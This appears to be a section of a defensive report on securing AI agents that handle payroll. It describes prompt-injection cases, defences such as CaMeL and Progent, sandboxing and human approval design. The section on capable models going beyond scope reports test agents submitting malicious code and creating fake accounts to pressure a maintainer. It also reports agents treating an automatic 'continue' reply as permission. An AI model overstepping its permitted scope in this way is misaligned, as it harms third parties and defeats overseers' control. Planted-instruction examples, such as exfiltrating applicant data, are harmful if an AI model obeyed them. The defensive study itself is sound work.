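| Integrity | Tool results, databases, agents | Trusted, unfiltered | HR tickets are unfiltered |

For each request, SEAgent draws a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved, with an arrow wherever information passes between them. Before each tool call, SEAgent checks the graph against its rules, starting with the most specific. Each rule describes a path and its labels, and specifies whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. One rule denies any write of moderate or high sensitivity that follows unfiltered external material. If Maria's agent reads a ticket and then tries to change a bank account, this rule blocks the change however the ticket is worded. If no rule matches,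 SEAgent allows the call.

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps tools apart. They used two injection tests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, and a set of ordinary tasks called API-Bank.

| Measure | Unprotected | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Successful attacks through tool results, InjecAgent | 7–46% | 0% | 0% |
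| Successful attacks through a planted database entry, InjecAgent | 50–80% | 3–55% | 0% |
| Correct tool calls, API-Bank, one tool | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% |
| Correct tool calls, API-Bank, two tools | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% |
| Correct tool calls, API-Bank, three or more tools | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% |
| Ordinary tasks wrongly blocked, API-Bank | Not applicable | 5–18% | 0–5% |

Checking the rules took at most about 6 milliseconds. SEAgent also has a memory component that carries labelled information from one request to the next. With memory switched on, average correctness was 68.29%, compared with 72.97% for the unprotected agent. In two-tool tasks, it was 50%, compared with 74.39%.

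The 0% is impressive but partly follows from the design. An agent that is barred from writing anything sensitive after reading outside text will resist most injections, but it will also fail at tasks that require such writes. Both of the ordinary tasks that SEAgent wrongly blocked involved Wikipedia, which carried the "unfiltered" label. The raise could be blocked for the same reason. If `find_workers` returns a free-text comment with each record, the tool should carry that label too, and the rule would then block all 80 pay changes. A version that returns only employee numbers, departments and salaries could count as trusted.

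There is less evidence on systems with several agents. Ji and colleagues worked through only one case of untrusted agents and confused deputies, in which a search agent got a smart-lock agent to unlock a door. They also ran travel and mortgage tasks with several agents, and SEAgent used roughly a third fewer tokens. But they ran those tasks without the labels and rules, so the results can't show how often the rules would obstruct legitimate work.

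Labels can also be wrong, and most of the rules don't apply to a tool marked "low" by mistake. When a language model and people labelled the same 80 tools, they agreed closely overall (a Cohen's kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less on sensitivity (0.77).

A payroll agent that writes code poses another problem because the graph records tool calls. If the agent's only tool runs a program, all 81 API calls may appear as one step, so the employer would have to apply the rules at the connection to the HR system. The published rules also probably would not have saved PocketOS's database, because there was no attacker and a token in a local file matches none of the paths they deny.

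### When capable models go beyond their scope

Ji and colleagues' assumption that agents escalate only under attack now looks doubtful. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed 122 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so there were fewer than 19 separate failures. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though no real-world harm resulted.

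The agents had live internet access, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet. Willison finds the outcome entirely unsurprising in such a permissive setup. But Anthropic, the developer, writes that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it could not identify a single root cause.

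AISI then built a simulation to study the behaviour safely. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave models security challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve. Other language models simulated the internet, and the classifiers were off again. GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code in out-of-scope software in 29% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6%, and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios.

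In the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early testing, adding a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope cut the runs with unsanctioned actions from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. In the same scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs. An automatic reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and it treated this as approval in 44% of runs. Souly and colleagues think the model may have recognised the simulation, and that this may explain some of its behaviour.

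OpenAI reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the opposite of AISI's ranking. Both could be true, because AISI looked for hard cases and OpenAI used its own set of evaluations. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, OpenAI has since suspended the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over this kind of behaviour. The decision suggests that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

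None of these were HR deployments, and the rates don't carry over to HR work. AISI asked its agents to break into systems, removed safeguards that a customer would normally have, and often left the agents without a permitted way to succeed. A payroll agent, by contrast, mostly does work that its tools allow.

The same situation can still arise in payroll whenever the HR system refuses a change and the agent has another way to make it. PocketOS is the closer comparison because its agent was doing routine work and nobody had asked it to attack anything. The extra sentence about scope would probably have an effect in the same direction in payroll, though the size may differ. Clear instructions are worth writing, but an employer shouldn't rely on them. An automatic "continue" message must never count as approval for a pay change.

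An employer can test whether the agent extends its own permissions by using its copy of the HR system. The tester puts a decoy key in a file the agent can read. The key opens nothing, but it raises an alarm when anyone uses it. The tester then blocks one of the 80 pay changes and has the agent run the raise. A sound agent reports 79 completed changes and one that was blocked. If the alarm goes off, the employer should look for real keys the agent can reach before adjusting the prompt.

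## Define the allowed actions and enforce them outside the model

When the HR system refuses a change, an agent can only try other routes that the employer allows. The employer can list the actions the agent may take, set limits on each, and have ordinary software enforce both. That software has to run outside the model, because written rules did not stop the agents at Replit and PocketOS.

### Three ways to connect an agent

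Developers can give the agent a fixed set of actions, let it write code that can call only those actions, or let it write code that calls the HR system's API directly.

| | Fixed action set | Code that can call only the set | Code with direct API access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | One listed action at a time | Loops and calculations over the listed actions | Anything its credential permits |
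| What people can check in advance | Every action and its limits | Every action and its limits, but not how a future program will combine them | The credential's permissions |
| What the employer maintains | A tool for each kind of job | The same tools, plus a sandbox | A sandbox, plus rules for every API operation it wants to restrict |

The fixed action set is the easiest to audit. Its strictest form is what *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) calls the "action-selector" pattern. The model translates a request into one of the listed actions and never receives the result, so no text in an HR record can reach it. This works for an employee who wants a copy of a payslip, but not for the raise, because the agent has to read the list of Support staff before it can propose new salaries. Most fixed sets return results to the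 model, so they don't have this protection.

Code that can call only the allowed actions can still run them efficiently in a loop. Chi points out in *MCP Code Mode* that this concentrates the risk in the one tool that runs code, which makes the risk easier to review but requires a sandbox.

Cloudflare's sandbox, for example, gives the program only the permitted functions. Varda and Pai prefer this to filtering network traffic. With a filter, the supervising program may not reliably identify legitimate requests, and the model has to predict which ones the filter will block. Each program also runs in a new sandbox, which the software discards afterwards.

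Direct API access is best for jobs nobody foresaw, such as a one-off correction after a merger, because nobody has to write a tool first. But someone still has to go through the API's operations and restrict the dangerous ones, and will probably miss a few. For payroll, direct access is reasonable on a test copy or with a read-only credential, but it is hard to justify for changing live salaries.

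An employer can mix these designs. The agent's code might read the worker data it needs and do its own calculations, but change pay only through one function. Every recurring job then needs such a function, with an owner who tests it and updates it when the vendor changes the API. That is manageable for ten payroll jobs but probably not for three hundred.

### `propose_raise`: one narrow action

For the 3% raise, that one function could look like this:

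```
propose_raise(
    approval_id       text
    effective_date    date
    changes           list of:
        employee_id            text
        current_monthly_pay    dollars and cents
        new_monthly_pay        dollars and cents
)

Limits stored with approval SUP-2026-11:
    employees         80 listed employee numbers, each at most once
    new_monthly_pay   at most 3% above pay on the approval date
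    effective_date    2026-11-01
    total increase    at most $12,000 a month, across all calls
```

The function produces a change set, which is the complete list of records the request would alter, with their old and new values. An ordinary program, not the function, writes the salaries once the change set has the approval it needs.

The compensation team stores the limits when it approves the raise, and the agent cannot edit them. If the agent drew up the list of 80 employees, the function would only be checking the agent's changes against the agent's own list.

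The agent sends all the changes in one list so the function can check the count and the total together. If the agent sent one employee per call, each $150 raise would be far below $12,000, and the function would have to keep a running total. The field for current pay lets the function reject a change if the employee has been promoted in the meantime.

### The five payroll errors against these limits

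The limits catch three of the five payroll errors described earlier, and one of those three only if the limits are worded carefully.

| Error | Limit that catches it | Is an exact match needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing department filter | The list of 80 employees, and the total ($180,000) | No |
| Raise sent twice | The 3% limit and the total | No, but both limits must take the first run into account |
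| Only the first page of 50 names | None, because 50 raises cost $7,500 | Yes, all 80 employees must appear |
| Effective date of 1 October | The effective date | Yes, and the limit already requires one |
| Monthly figure in an annual field | None, because pay falls to about $429 | Yes, or at least a rule that pay cannot fall |

Maximums catch errors that pay people too much, but not a raise that is too small, goes to too few people or turns into a pay cut. For this approval, the employer should replace "at most 3%" with "exactly 3%, rounded to the cent" and require all 80 employee numbers. If managers could choose any raise up to 3%, the function couldn't require an exact figure. It could still require an entry for every employee, even those getting no raise, and reject any salary below the current one.

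The doubled raise shows how much the wording of a limit matters. A limit of 3% above *current* pay allows the second raise, because $5,304.50 is 3% above $5,150. A limit of 3% above pay at the approval date blocks it, because the two raises together increase pay by 6.09%. A $12,000 limit applied separately to each run would also block the second raise, which adds $12,360. But a limit of $12,500, set to leave room for rounding, would allow it.

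If the approval already contains all 80 new salaries and every change must match it exactly, the agent only has to name the approval, and an ordinary import would work as well. The agent is more useful earlier, when someone has to turn a memo into a list and work out who was on loan or on probation. Limits also can't correct a mistake in the approval itself, so if the compensation team lists 83 people instead of 80, the function will accept all 83 raises.

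### Two legitimate actions that permit theft

Changing a bank account is a routine payroll task. So is issuing an off-cycle payment, which is a payment outside the monthly run, such as a leaver's final wages. An agent that can do both can be used to steal:

1. It replaces an employee's bank account with the thief's.
2. It issues an off-cycle payment of $5,000 to that employee.
3. It restores the original account.

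Every call in a theft can be within its own limits. The employee's next salary arrives as usual, so the first sign may be an unexplained payment on a payslip.

Reviewing each action separately would not reveal this, and reviewing every combination soon becomes impractical, since the 54 Workday tools that write or delete data already form 1,431 pairs. Sorting the actions by what they control is easier: who is on the payroll, how much they earn, where the money goes, when it is sent, and who gets notified. An agent that can act in two of these groups needs closer review. For example, creating an employee and setting a salary can put an invented person on the payroll, while changing an employee's email address and then their bank account can hide the bank change from them.

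A rule can also cover the order of events. The employer could block off-cycle payments to any account that changed in the past 30 days, unless someone has confirmed the account with the employee. The rule should use the HR system's history rather than the current program's, because a thief could change the account one day and issue the payment on another.

### Separation of duties between agents

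Payroll departments limit this kind of theft through separation of duties, the rule that no single party may carry out every step of a sensitive transaction. One person enters the bank account and another releases the payment. An employer can do the same with agents by giving one agent a credential for bank details and another a credential for payments.

Separate credentials for the two agents aren't enough if the same payroll administrator authorises both, because that person's login is still enough to carry out the whole theft. The users need separate roles too, and neither agent should be able to change the other's permissions.

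The separation also fails if one agent can tell the other what to do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed this with three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL, a defence explained below that stops text in a tool's results from changing an agent's plan.

1. A user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack.
2. The database agent fetched the records, one of which contained a planted instruction.
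3. The coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the notification agent.
4. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request. It sent the summary to Julie and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

The planted text became a trusted instruction when it passed from one agent to the next, although no agent's own defence had failed. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each message into two parts. One part contains instructions and may not include anything from a tool, while the other contains data that the receiving agent's planning model never reads. In payroll, the bank-details agent could pass on an employee number as data, but not a sentence from a ticket.

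Employers can have a second agent check the first. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving an automated checker a different prompt, persona or model so that it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes. This helps, but the same attack strategies often work on models from different developers, so for payments at least one of the separate parties should be a person or a fixed rule.

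### Enforcing the limits on each call

A list of permitted actions is useful only if the agent has no other way to reach the payroll system. The steps below show how the software can enforce the list for a single call.

1. The agent's program runs in a sandbox. It can read the files for this task, write to a temporary folder and connect to one address, that of the broker.
2. The program calls `propose_raise`. The call goes to the broker, an ordinary program outside the sandbox that holds the credential for the HR system.
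3. The broker checks that the task is still open and that the call meets the policy.
4. If so, the broker attaches the credential and forwards the call. Otherwise it returns an error and logs the attempt.
5. The HR system checks the user's permissions and starts its usual business process.
6. When the task ends, the broker stops accepting its calls.

The sandbox has to restrict both file and network access, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains. A manipulated agent with unrestricted network access can send out anything it can read, and one with unrestricted file access can change system files and escape the sandbox.

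Anthropic's security guide for its coding agent describes a stricter setup in which the sandbox has no network, only a local connection to a proxy that adds credentials and logs traffic. The guide warns that the default proxy in Anthropic's own sandbox software relies on the address a program gives and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so the program may be able to disguise where it is connecting. It also warns that even a read-only folder can contain credentials.

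The web version of Anthropic's coding agent already uses a broker for git. The sandbox holds only a limited credential for the broker. According to Anthropic, the broker checks this credential and the content of the request, such as whether the agent is pushing to the permitted branch, and only then attaches the real token. A payroll broker could check the approval number and the 80 employees in the same way.

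The broker can only check what it can read. Calls from ordinary programs are usually encrypted all the way to the HR system, so the broker would have to decrypt them first. Offering `propose_raise` as a function avoids this, because the broker receives the inputs directly and makes the encrypted call itself. The broker is a valuable target because it holds the credential, so it should be small and well tested, and the credential should allow only what its functions need.

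The policy might contain these rules:

```
forbid  change_bank_account
allow   find_workers    when department == "Support"
allow   propose_raise   when approval_id == "SUP-2026-11"
                        and effective_date == "2026-11-01"
block everything else
```

The last line matters most, because it also covers tools that someone adds later.

Permissions should also end with the task. An ordinary OAuth scope such as `compensation.write` doesn't specify which raise it is for. RFC 9396, a 2023 extension to OAuth, lets a program request more specific permission in a field called `authorization_details`:

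```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "payroll_raise",
  "locations": ["https://hr.example.com"],
  "actions": ["propose"],
  "identifier": "SUP-2026-11",
  "effective_date": "2026-11-01",
  "max_monthly_total": "12000.00"
}]
```

RFC 9396 defines some common fields, such as `actions` and `identifier`, and lets each API add its own, such as the date and the total in this example. These fields limit what the token can be used for, and its expiry time limits how long it works. An hour would be enough for the raise, and the broker can cancel the permission sooner if the job finishes early. If the HR system doesn't support these fields, the broker has to enforce the limits in them.

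Permissions can also change within a task. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the agent only the tool it needs for the current step. For example, `propose_raise` would be unavailable while the agent reads worker records.

### Why a sandbox alone doesn't stop a harmful payroll call

Suppose the employer has a good sandbox but no policy check. The program with the missing department filter reads no forbidden files and connects only to the HR system, which is allowed, but it changes 1,200 salaries. The sandbox doesn't stop it because harmful calls go to the same address as correct ones.

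Anthropic warns that an agent can also send data out through any domain on the allowed list. A manipulated program could copy salaries into a comment field that other employees can read, while connecting only to the HR system.

A sandbox is still necessary because the program could otherwise bypass the broker. But it protects only the computer and the network, so the payroll needs separate rules.

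### Six design patterns against prompt injection

Researchers have also looked for ways to limit what an agent can do after it reads hostile text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They suggest building more limited agents instead, and describe six patterns for doing so. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must never be able to trigger a harmful action.

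| Pattern | How it works | Payroll example | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks a listed action and gets no result back | Requesting a payslip | Nothing, if it is in the records; a user's own message can still select the wrong action |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes the list of calls before reading any data | Find workers, then propose raises | Change the values in those calls |
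| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Screening CVs | Get its own CV misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another, without tools, reads untrusted text | Taking a leave date from a ticket | Supply a false date |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a whole program before reading any data | The loop for the raise | Change values the program uses |
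| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Answering a question about pay bands | Affect the initial search |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support the patterns with reasoning and ten case studies, one of them on screening CVs, rather than with measured attack rates.

Plan-then-execute is probably the easiest to add to an existing agent. If the plan for sorting tickets contains no call that changes a bank account, text in a ticket can't add one. However, a fixed plan doesn't protect the data that passes between its steps. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of a plan to summarise a company report and email the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the report can't add a second recipient, but can put a phishing message in the summary.

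### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns and also tracks where each value came from.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside data, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. If the program needs a value from a ticket, a second model, which has no tools, extracts it.
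3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or blocks the call.

A planted sentence therefore can't add a bank-account change to the program. If the user did ask for one, a policy can reject an account number that came from a ticket. The employer has to write that policy, because without it an attacker can still change the values in a planned call, much as Ji and colleagues did when they changed who got access to a front door.

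CaMeL blocks nearly all attacks in tests, but agents complete fewer tasks with it. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and tested five models without data policies. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and in none when messages between agents were also split into instructions and data. On a separate set of professional tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Splitting the messages lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

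Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test, and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive ones could still succeed, so CaMeL may still be worth using with a strong model.

Some of the lost tasks fail because CaMeL's planning model has to write code that handles a tool's result before anyone has seen that result. Developers must therefore document the exact format of each result, which is a small one-time job for a handful of payroll tools. CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

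### Progent: a rule for every tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call against rules like those in the payroll policy above. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and can propose new ones as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then determines whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. If so, the new rules need approval. Otherwise, they take effect at once.

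With GPT-4o, Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a similar benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent. In these tests, the software approved every request for wider permissions, to simulate a careless user. On AgentDojo, only 6% of rule changes needed approval, and no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed those changes and the initial rules.

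The rules still depend on whoever writes them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that handwritten rules are prone to error and that hostile text in a tool's result may lead the model to loosen them. The solver can detect when a rule has been loosened, but somebody still has to reject the change.

Handwritten rules are more practical in payroll than in a general assistant, because the employer knows in advance what a raise should involve. Shi and colleagues reduced successful attacks on ASB to zero with handwritten rules. Their published rule language can compare a call's inputs with fixed values and count the items in a list, but it cannot add up 80 raises. The $12,000 limit would therefore have to be built into `propose_raise` itself.

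### Stronger designs from 2026

CaMeL and Progent rely on a model to write the program or the rules. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested how well this works with 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run on an employer's own hardware. They compared CaMeL and Progent with two related defences, IPIGuard and DRIFT, and with their own design, CapLite.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
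|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.66% | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.85% | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 3.12% | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 1.54% | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 0.14% | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0% | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

The models' mistakes affected Progent and CaMeL differently. Progent's rules allowed attacks with 14 of the 15 models and also blocked many legitimate calls. CaMeL's programs rarely allowed an attack, but with one model 68% of the programs wouldn't run. In the two model families that Xu and colleagues compared by size, Progent let more attacks through with larger models. An employer that runs a small model to keep salary data in-house therefore shouldn't assume that Progent's results with GPT-4o will carry over.

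In CapLite, ordinary code makes the security decisions. The model finalizes the list of changes before it reads any data. Before each change, the code checks that every recipient, amount and record number exactly matches a value in the user's request. If a value isn't in the request, CapLite asks the user to confirm it. When Xu and colleagues let the model add changes after reading the data, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded.

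CapLite would struggle with the request for the 3% raise. Maria names neither the 80 employees nor their new salaries, so she would have to confirm them all. A plan can also contain at most ten calls and no loops. `propose_raise` would help with these limits because it needs only one call for the whole list. The function could also let Maria cite the approval number and then look up the employees itself, so that she wouldn't have to confirm every employee and salary.

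CapLite also doesn't protect dates or free text, so an instruction hidden in a record could move the raise from November to October, at a cost of $12,000, without breaking CapLite's guarantee. The fixed date in `propose_raise` would prevent that change.

CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the program before any tool runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, convert the program into a diagram of every path it could take, then use a model checker, a program that tests all those paths against a rule. The rule might be that no payment may follow a bank-account change:

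```
on every path, at every step:
    if the program issues a payment,
    it has not already changed a bank account
```

If some path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path as an example, and the model can use it to repair the program. This is easier than dealing with the problem halfway through a pay run. The check assumes a loop could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs. It also covers only one program at a time, so it would miss a theft spread over two requests. Catching that still requires the HR system's history.

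### Attacks and errors these designs don't cover

Tests that use fixed attacks may overstate how well all these defences work. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model that kept rewriting its attacks after seeing which ones worked. One filter that had blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent then let 28% through, while Progent held up well. Attacks succeeded most often when the user let the material the agent read determine the action, as in "do what this memo says". A request that names the action and the approval is therefore safer.

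Hostile data can also change what a program does without adding any calls. Suppose a program restores an employee's full salary if a form lists them as back from leave. An employee who falsifies the form gets the full salary, even though the program has followed its plan exactly. The employer can reduce this risk by checking the form against another record.

CaMeL, Progent and CapLite all treat the user's request as trusted, so they don't protect against Tom asking the agent for a raise, or against a thief who has logged in as a payroll administrator. Delegated access blocks Tom's request, and separation of duties limits what the thief can do alone.

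The published tests also don't measure mistakes made without any hostile text. If Maria asks for the correct raise and the model leaves out the department filter, CaMeL would run the program unless someone had written a policy about which employees it may change. `propose_raise` would reject the list, because 1,120 of the employee numbers on it aren't part of the approval.

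## Decide which changes a person must approve

`propose_raise` can check the 80 raises only because the compensation team has already approved the names and amounts. Many payroll changes have no approved list to check against, and a fixed rule can't judge whether a decision was right. A person therefore has to approve some changes before they take effect, but someone who has to approve every change will probably stop reading them.

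### Four questions about a change

An employer can sort changes by how much money they involve, how many people they affect, whether someone can undo them before payday, and what legal effect they have. If these criteria call for different levels of approval, the strictest level applies. The thresholds below are invented for the 1,200-person employer.

| Question | A fixed rule is enough | A person approves first | A person makes the decision |
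|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to $250 a month per person | More than $250 | Not for this reason alone |
| People affected | Up to 10 | More than 10 | Not for this reason alone |
| Can someone undo it before payday? | Yes, and someone would notice the error | No, or nobody would notice | Not for this reason alone |
| Legal effect | None, or the employee's own choice | It carries out a court order or changes tax | It ends a job, disciplines someone or settles a dispute |

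The third question has two parts because staff can reverse an error only if they know about it. HR staff can overwrite a false bank account until the cut-off, but the false account doesn't change the payroll total, so the total gives them no reason to look. The answer also depends on when the change is made. Staff have weeks to find a wrong deduction entered on the 3rd but almost no time to find one entered an hour before the cut-off, so the employer could require a person to approve all late changes.

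The count of people affected has to include every change made under one request. Otherwise, an agent that splits the 80 raises into eight batches of ten would never reach the threshold.

### Eight common actions, and how Paychex sorts them

The payroll company Paychex sorts such tasks into four tiers in *Agentic AI in Payroll Operations*, updated in June 2026. The tier depends on the consequences of a mistake and whether someone can correct it before it reaches an employee or a regulator. In Tier 1 the agent acts alone, and in Tier 2 it acts and people review the work. In Tier 3 the agent recommends and a person approves, and in Tier 4 it only gathers information for a person's decision.

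| Action | Route under the four questions | Reason | Paychex tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a home address within the same state | Fixed rule | No effect on pay | 3, if it counts as a manual adjustment to a record |
| Add $60 of missing hours from a signed timesheet | Fixed rule | Small, and the timesheet can confirm it | 2 |
| Change one person's benefit deduction by $40 after enrolment | Fixed rule | Small, and the employee chose it | 2 |
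| Apply the 3% raise to 80 people | Person approves | Number of people | Not listed |
| Replace an employee's bank account | Person approves, after someone confirms it with the employee | Nobody else would notice before payday | Not listed |
| Issue a $5,000 off-cycle payment | Person approves | Size, and the money leaves before the next pay run | 3 |
| Start a wage garnishment (a deduction ordered by a court or agency to pay a debt) | Person approves, with the order at hand | Legal effect | 3 and 4 |
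| Dismiss someone and issue final pay | Person decides | Legal effect | 4 for the final pay |

The two schemes mostly agree, but Paychex doesn't mention bank details, and its two questions leave out the number of people affected, which is the only reason the 80 raises need approval here. Paychex also lists garnishments in two tiers. This may reflect a real difference, since copying an amount from a court order takes less judgement than dealing with two conflicting orders, but an employer has to decide which cases belong in which tier.

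Tier 2 is also ambiguous. In the table in Paychex's article, a person reviews everything the agent does, but the text describes exception reports, where only the exceptions go to a specialist. If only exceptions go to a specialist, the other changes count as reviewed only if the rule that picks exceptions could have caught their errors.

One of its suggested rules flags any payment more than 10% outside an employee's normal range. That rule would catch only one of the five payroll errors described earlier, the monthly figure entered in an annual field. It would miss the doubled raise, which adds 6.09% to each person's pay, and the other three errors, which change nobody's pay by more than 3%. A percentage limit per person helps catch typing errors but does little to show whether a group raise is correct.

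Paychex also suggests that a task can sometimes move from Tier 3 to Tier 2 after several consistent pay cycles. This is reasonable for tasks that involve hundreds of similar entries each month, because each entry is a test. But several consistent cycles are weak evidence for a task the agent does only once a month. An agent that gets the job wrong one month in four still has an 18% chance of six straight months without an error. A task should move back to Tier 3 when the employer changes the model or the tools.

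### What the approver should see

Suppose the compensation team has made a mistake and approved 83 people, including the three on loan to another team. `propose_raise` accepts all 83, because they match the approval. The approver is the last person who could notice, and might see this above the full list of names:

```
Approval               SUP-2026-11: 3% raise, Support
Requested by           Maria, through the raise agent
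Effective date         1 November 2026
Records changed        83
Total increase         $12,450 a month
Smallest, largest      3.00%, 3.00%
Already applied?       No
Check these            3 people work for another team
Can be undone until    20 November (payroll cut-off)
```

Below this, each row would show an employee's name and number, the old salary, the new salary and the salary on the day of the approval. The rules have already checked the arithmetic, so the approver's time is better spent on what they can't check, such as whether people on loan should get the raise. Unusual cases like these need to come first, because few people would find them in an alphabetical list of 83 identical percentages.

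The screen should also show what else will change. If the HR system raises pension contributions along with pay, the change set should include both increases. The employer may have to run the change on its test copy to find such effects. For a change to a bank account, the approver needs to know who asked for it, from which login, and whether somebody has called the employee on a number that was on file before the request.

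The approver also needs to be able to reject individual changes. If the screen offers only "approve" and "cancel everything", people are more likely to approve all 83 raises because 80 of them are right. The screen should let them return the three wrong ones and approve the rest.

### A program, a summary or a change set

Agents that write code often ask the user to approve the code. This suits a developer who can read it, but a payroll manager may not notice a misspelt parameter, and the code doesn't list the people it will affect.

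A summary is easier to read, but it can match what the approver hopes to see even when the change is wrong. The model writes a sentence like "I will give 80 people in Support a 3% raise from 1 November" from its plan and whatever output it has read, so the summary will omit any error the model hasn't noticed. The agent in *SaaS-Bench* reported the date it had meant to enter instead of the one in the record. If planted text has led the agent to add a bank-account change, the same text can also make it leave that change out of the summary.

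A change set doesn't depend on the model's account of its own work. Ordinary software can compute it in four steps:

1. The agent's program runs with permission to read and propose, but not to write.
2. The payroll system, or the broker in front of it, collects every proposed change.
3. It looks up the current value of each field itself, instead of accepting the value the agent supplied.
4. It lists the old and new values, adds up the totals and compares them with the approval.

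Without the department filter, the list has 1,200 rows. A planted bank-account change appears as its own row, regardless of how the agent described it.

The doubled raise is harder to see, even on this screen, because the second run also appears as a 3% raise for the right 80 people from the right date. The approver can catch it only because the screen shows pay on the approval date and whether someone has already applied this approval.

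An agent can still add a useful explanation to the change set, such as how it interpreted the memo on probation. The approver should treat the explanation as the agent's reasoning and rely on the change set for the facts.

### Tie the approval to the exact list

An approval is safe only if the changes made are the ones the approver saw. Suppose someone reviews a list of 80 people on 28 October and approves the program that produced it. On 30 October the program runs again to write the salaries. Five people have moved to Support since the review, so it changes 85 salaries and adds $750 a month that nobody approved. Another person in Support has also been promoted to $5,600, and the program raises that to $5,768.

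The data changed after the approval, but the program is the same one the approver saw, so comparing its hash with the approved version would not help. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. An employee who can edit department codes could exploit it deliberately by moving a friend into Support after the approval. If the model also writes a new program for the second run, the approver has seen neither the new program nor its results.

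The remedy is to approve the list and then write that list, without running the agent's code again.

1. The broker freezes the change set and calculates its hash.
2. The approver reads the change set and approves it through a login that the agent can't use.
3. The broker stores the approval with the hash, the approver's name and an expiry time.
4. A small, fixed program writes the changes under these rules:

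```
stop if the hash of the change set differs from the approved hash
stop if the approval has expired or someone has already used it
for each row:
    if the current value equals the old value, write the new value
    otherwise leave the record alone and report it
mark the approval as used
```

If anyone adds, removes or edits a row after the approval, the hash no longer matches and the code writes nothing. The comparison inside the loop is the conditional write described earlier, so the promoted employee keeps her $5,600. It also makes an interrupted run safe to repeat, because the salaries already written no longer match the old values. The HR system has to compare and write in one operation, or another change could occur between the two steps. One-off payments have no old value to compare, so they need the idempotency keys described earlier.

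An employer has to decide in advance what happens to the other 79 people's raises. These don't depend on the promoted colleague's raise, so the program can write them and return only that colleague's row for a new decision. But if an employee moves to a new department and a new pay grade, the program should make both changes or neither, because making only one could leave a combination that nobody approved.

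With binding, some rows will need a second approval, because some records in a busy HR system will change between approval and execution. Running the change soon after approval keeps the number of these rows small. So does comparing only the fields that matter, so that a new phone number doesn't delay a raise.

### How well people check

Automation bias and approval fatigue both weaken approval. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output with too little checking. Experiments have demonstrated it in pilots and doctors, but an employer can't use those results to predict how many wrong salaries its own payroll manager would miss. Approval fatigue is a loss of attention caused by repetition. Someone who has approved fifty correct requests pays less attention to the next one.

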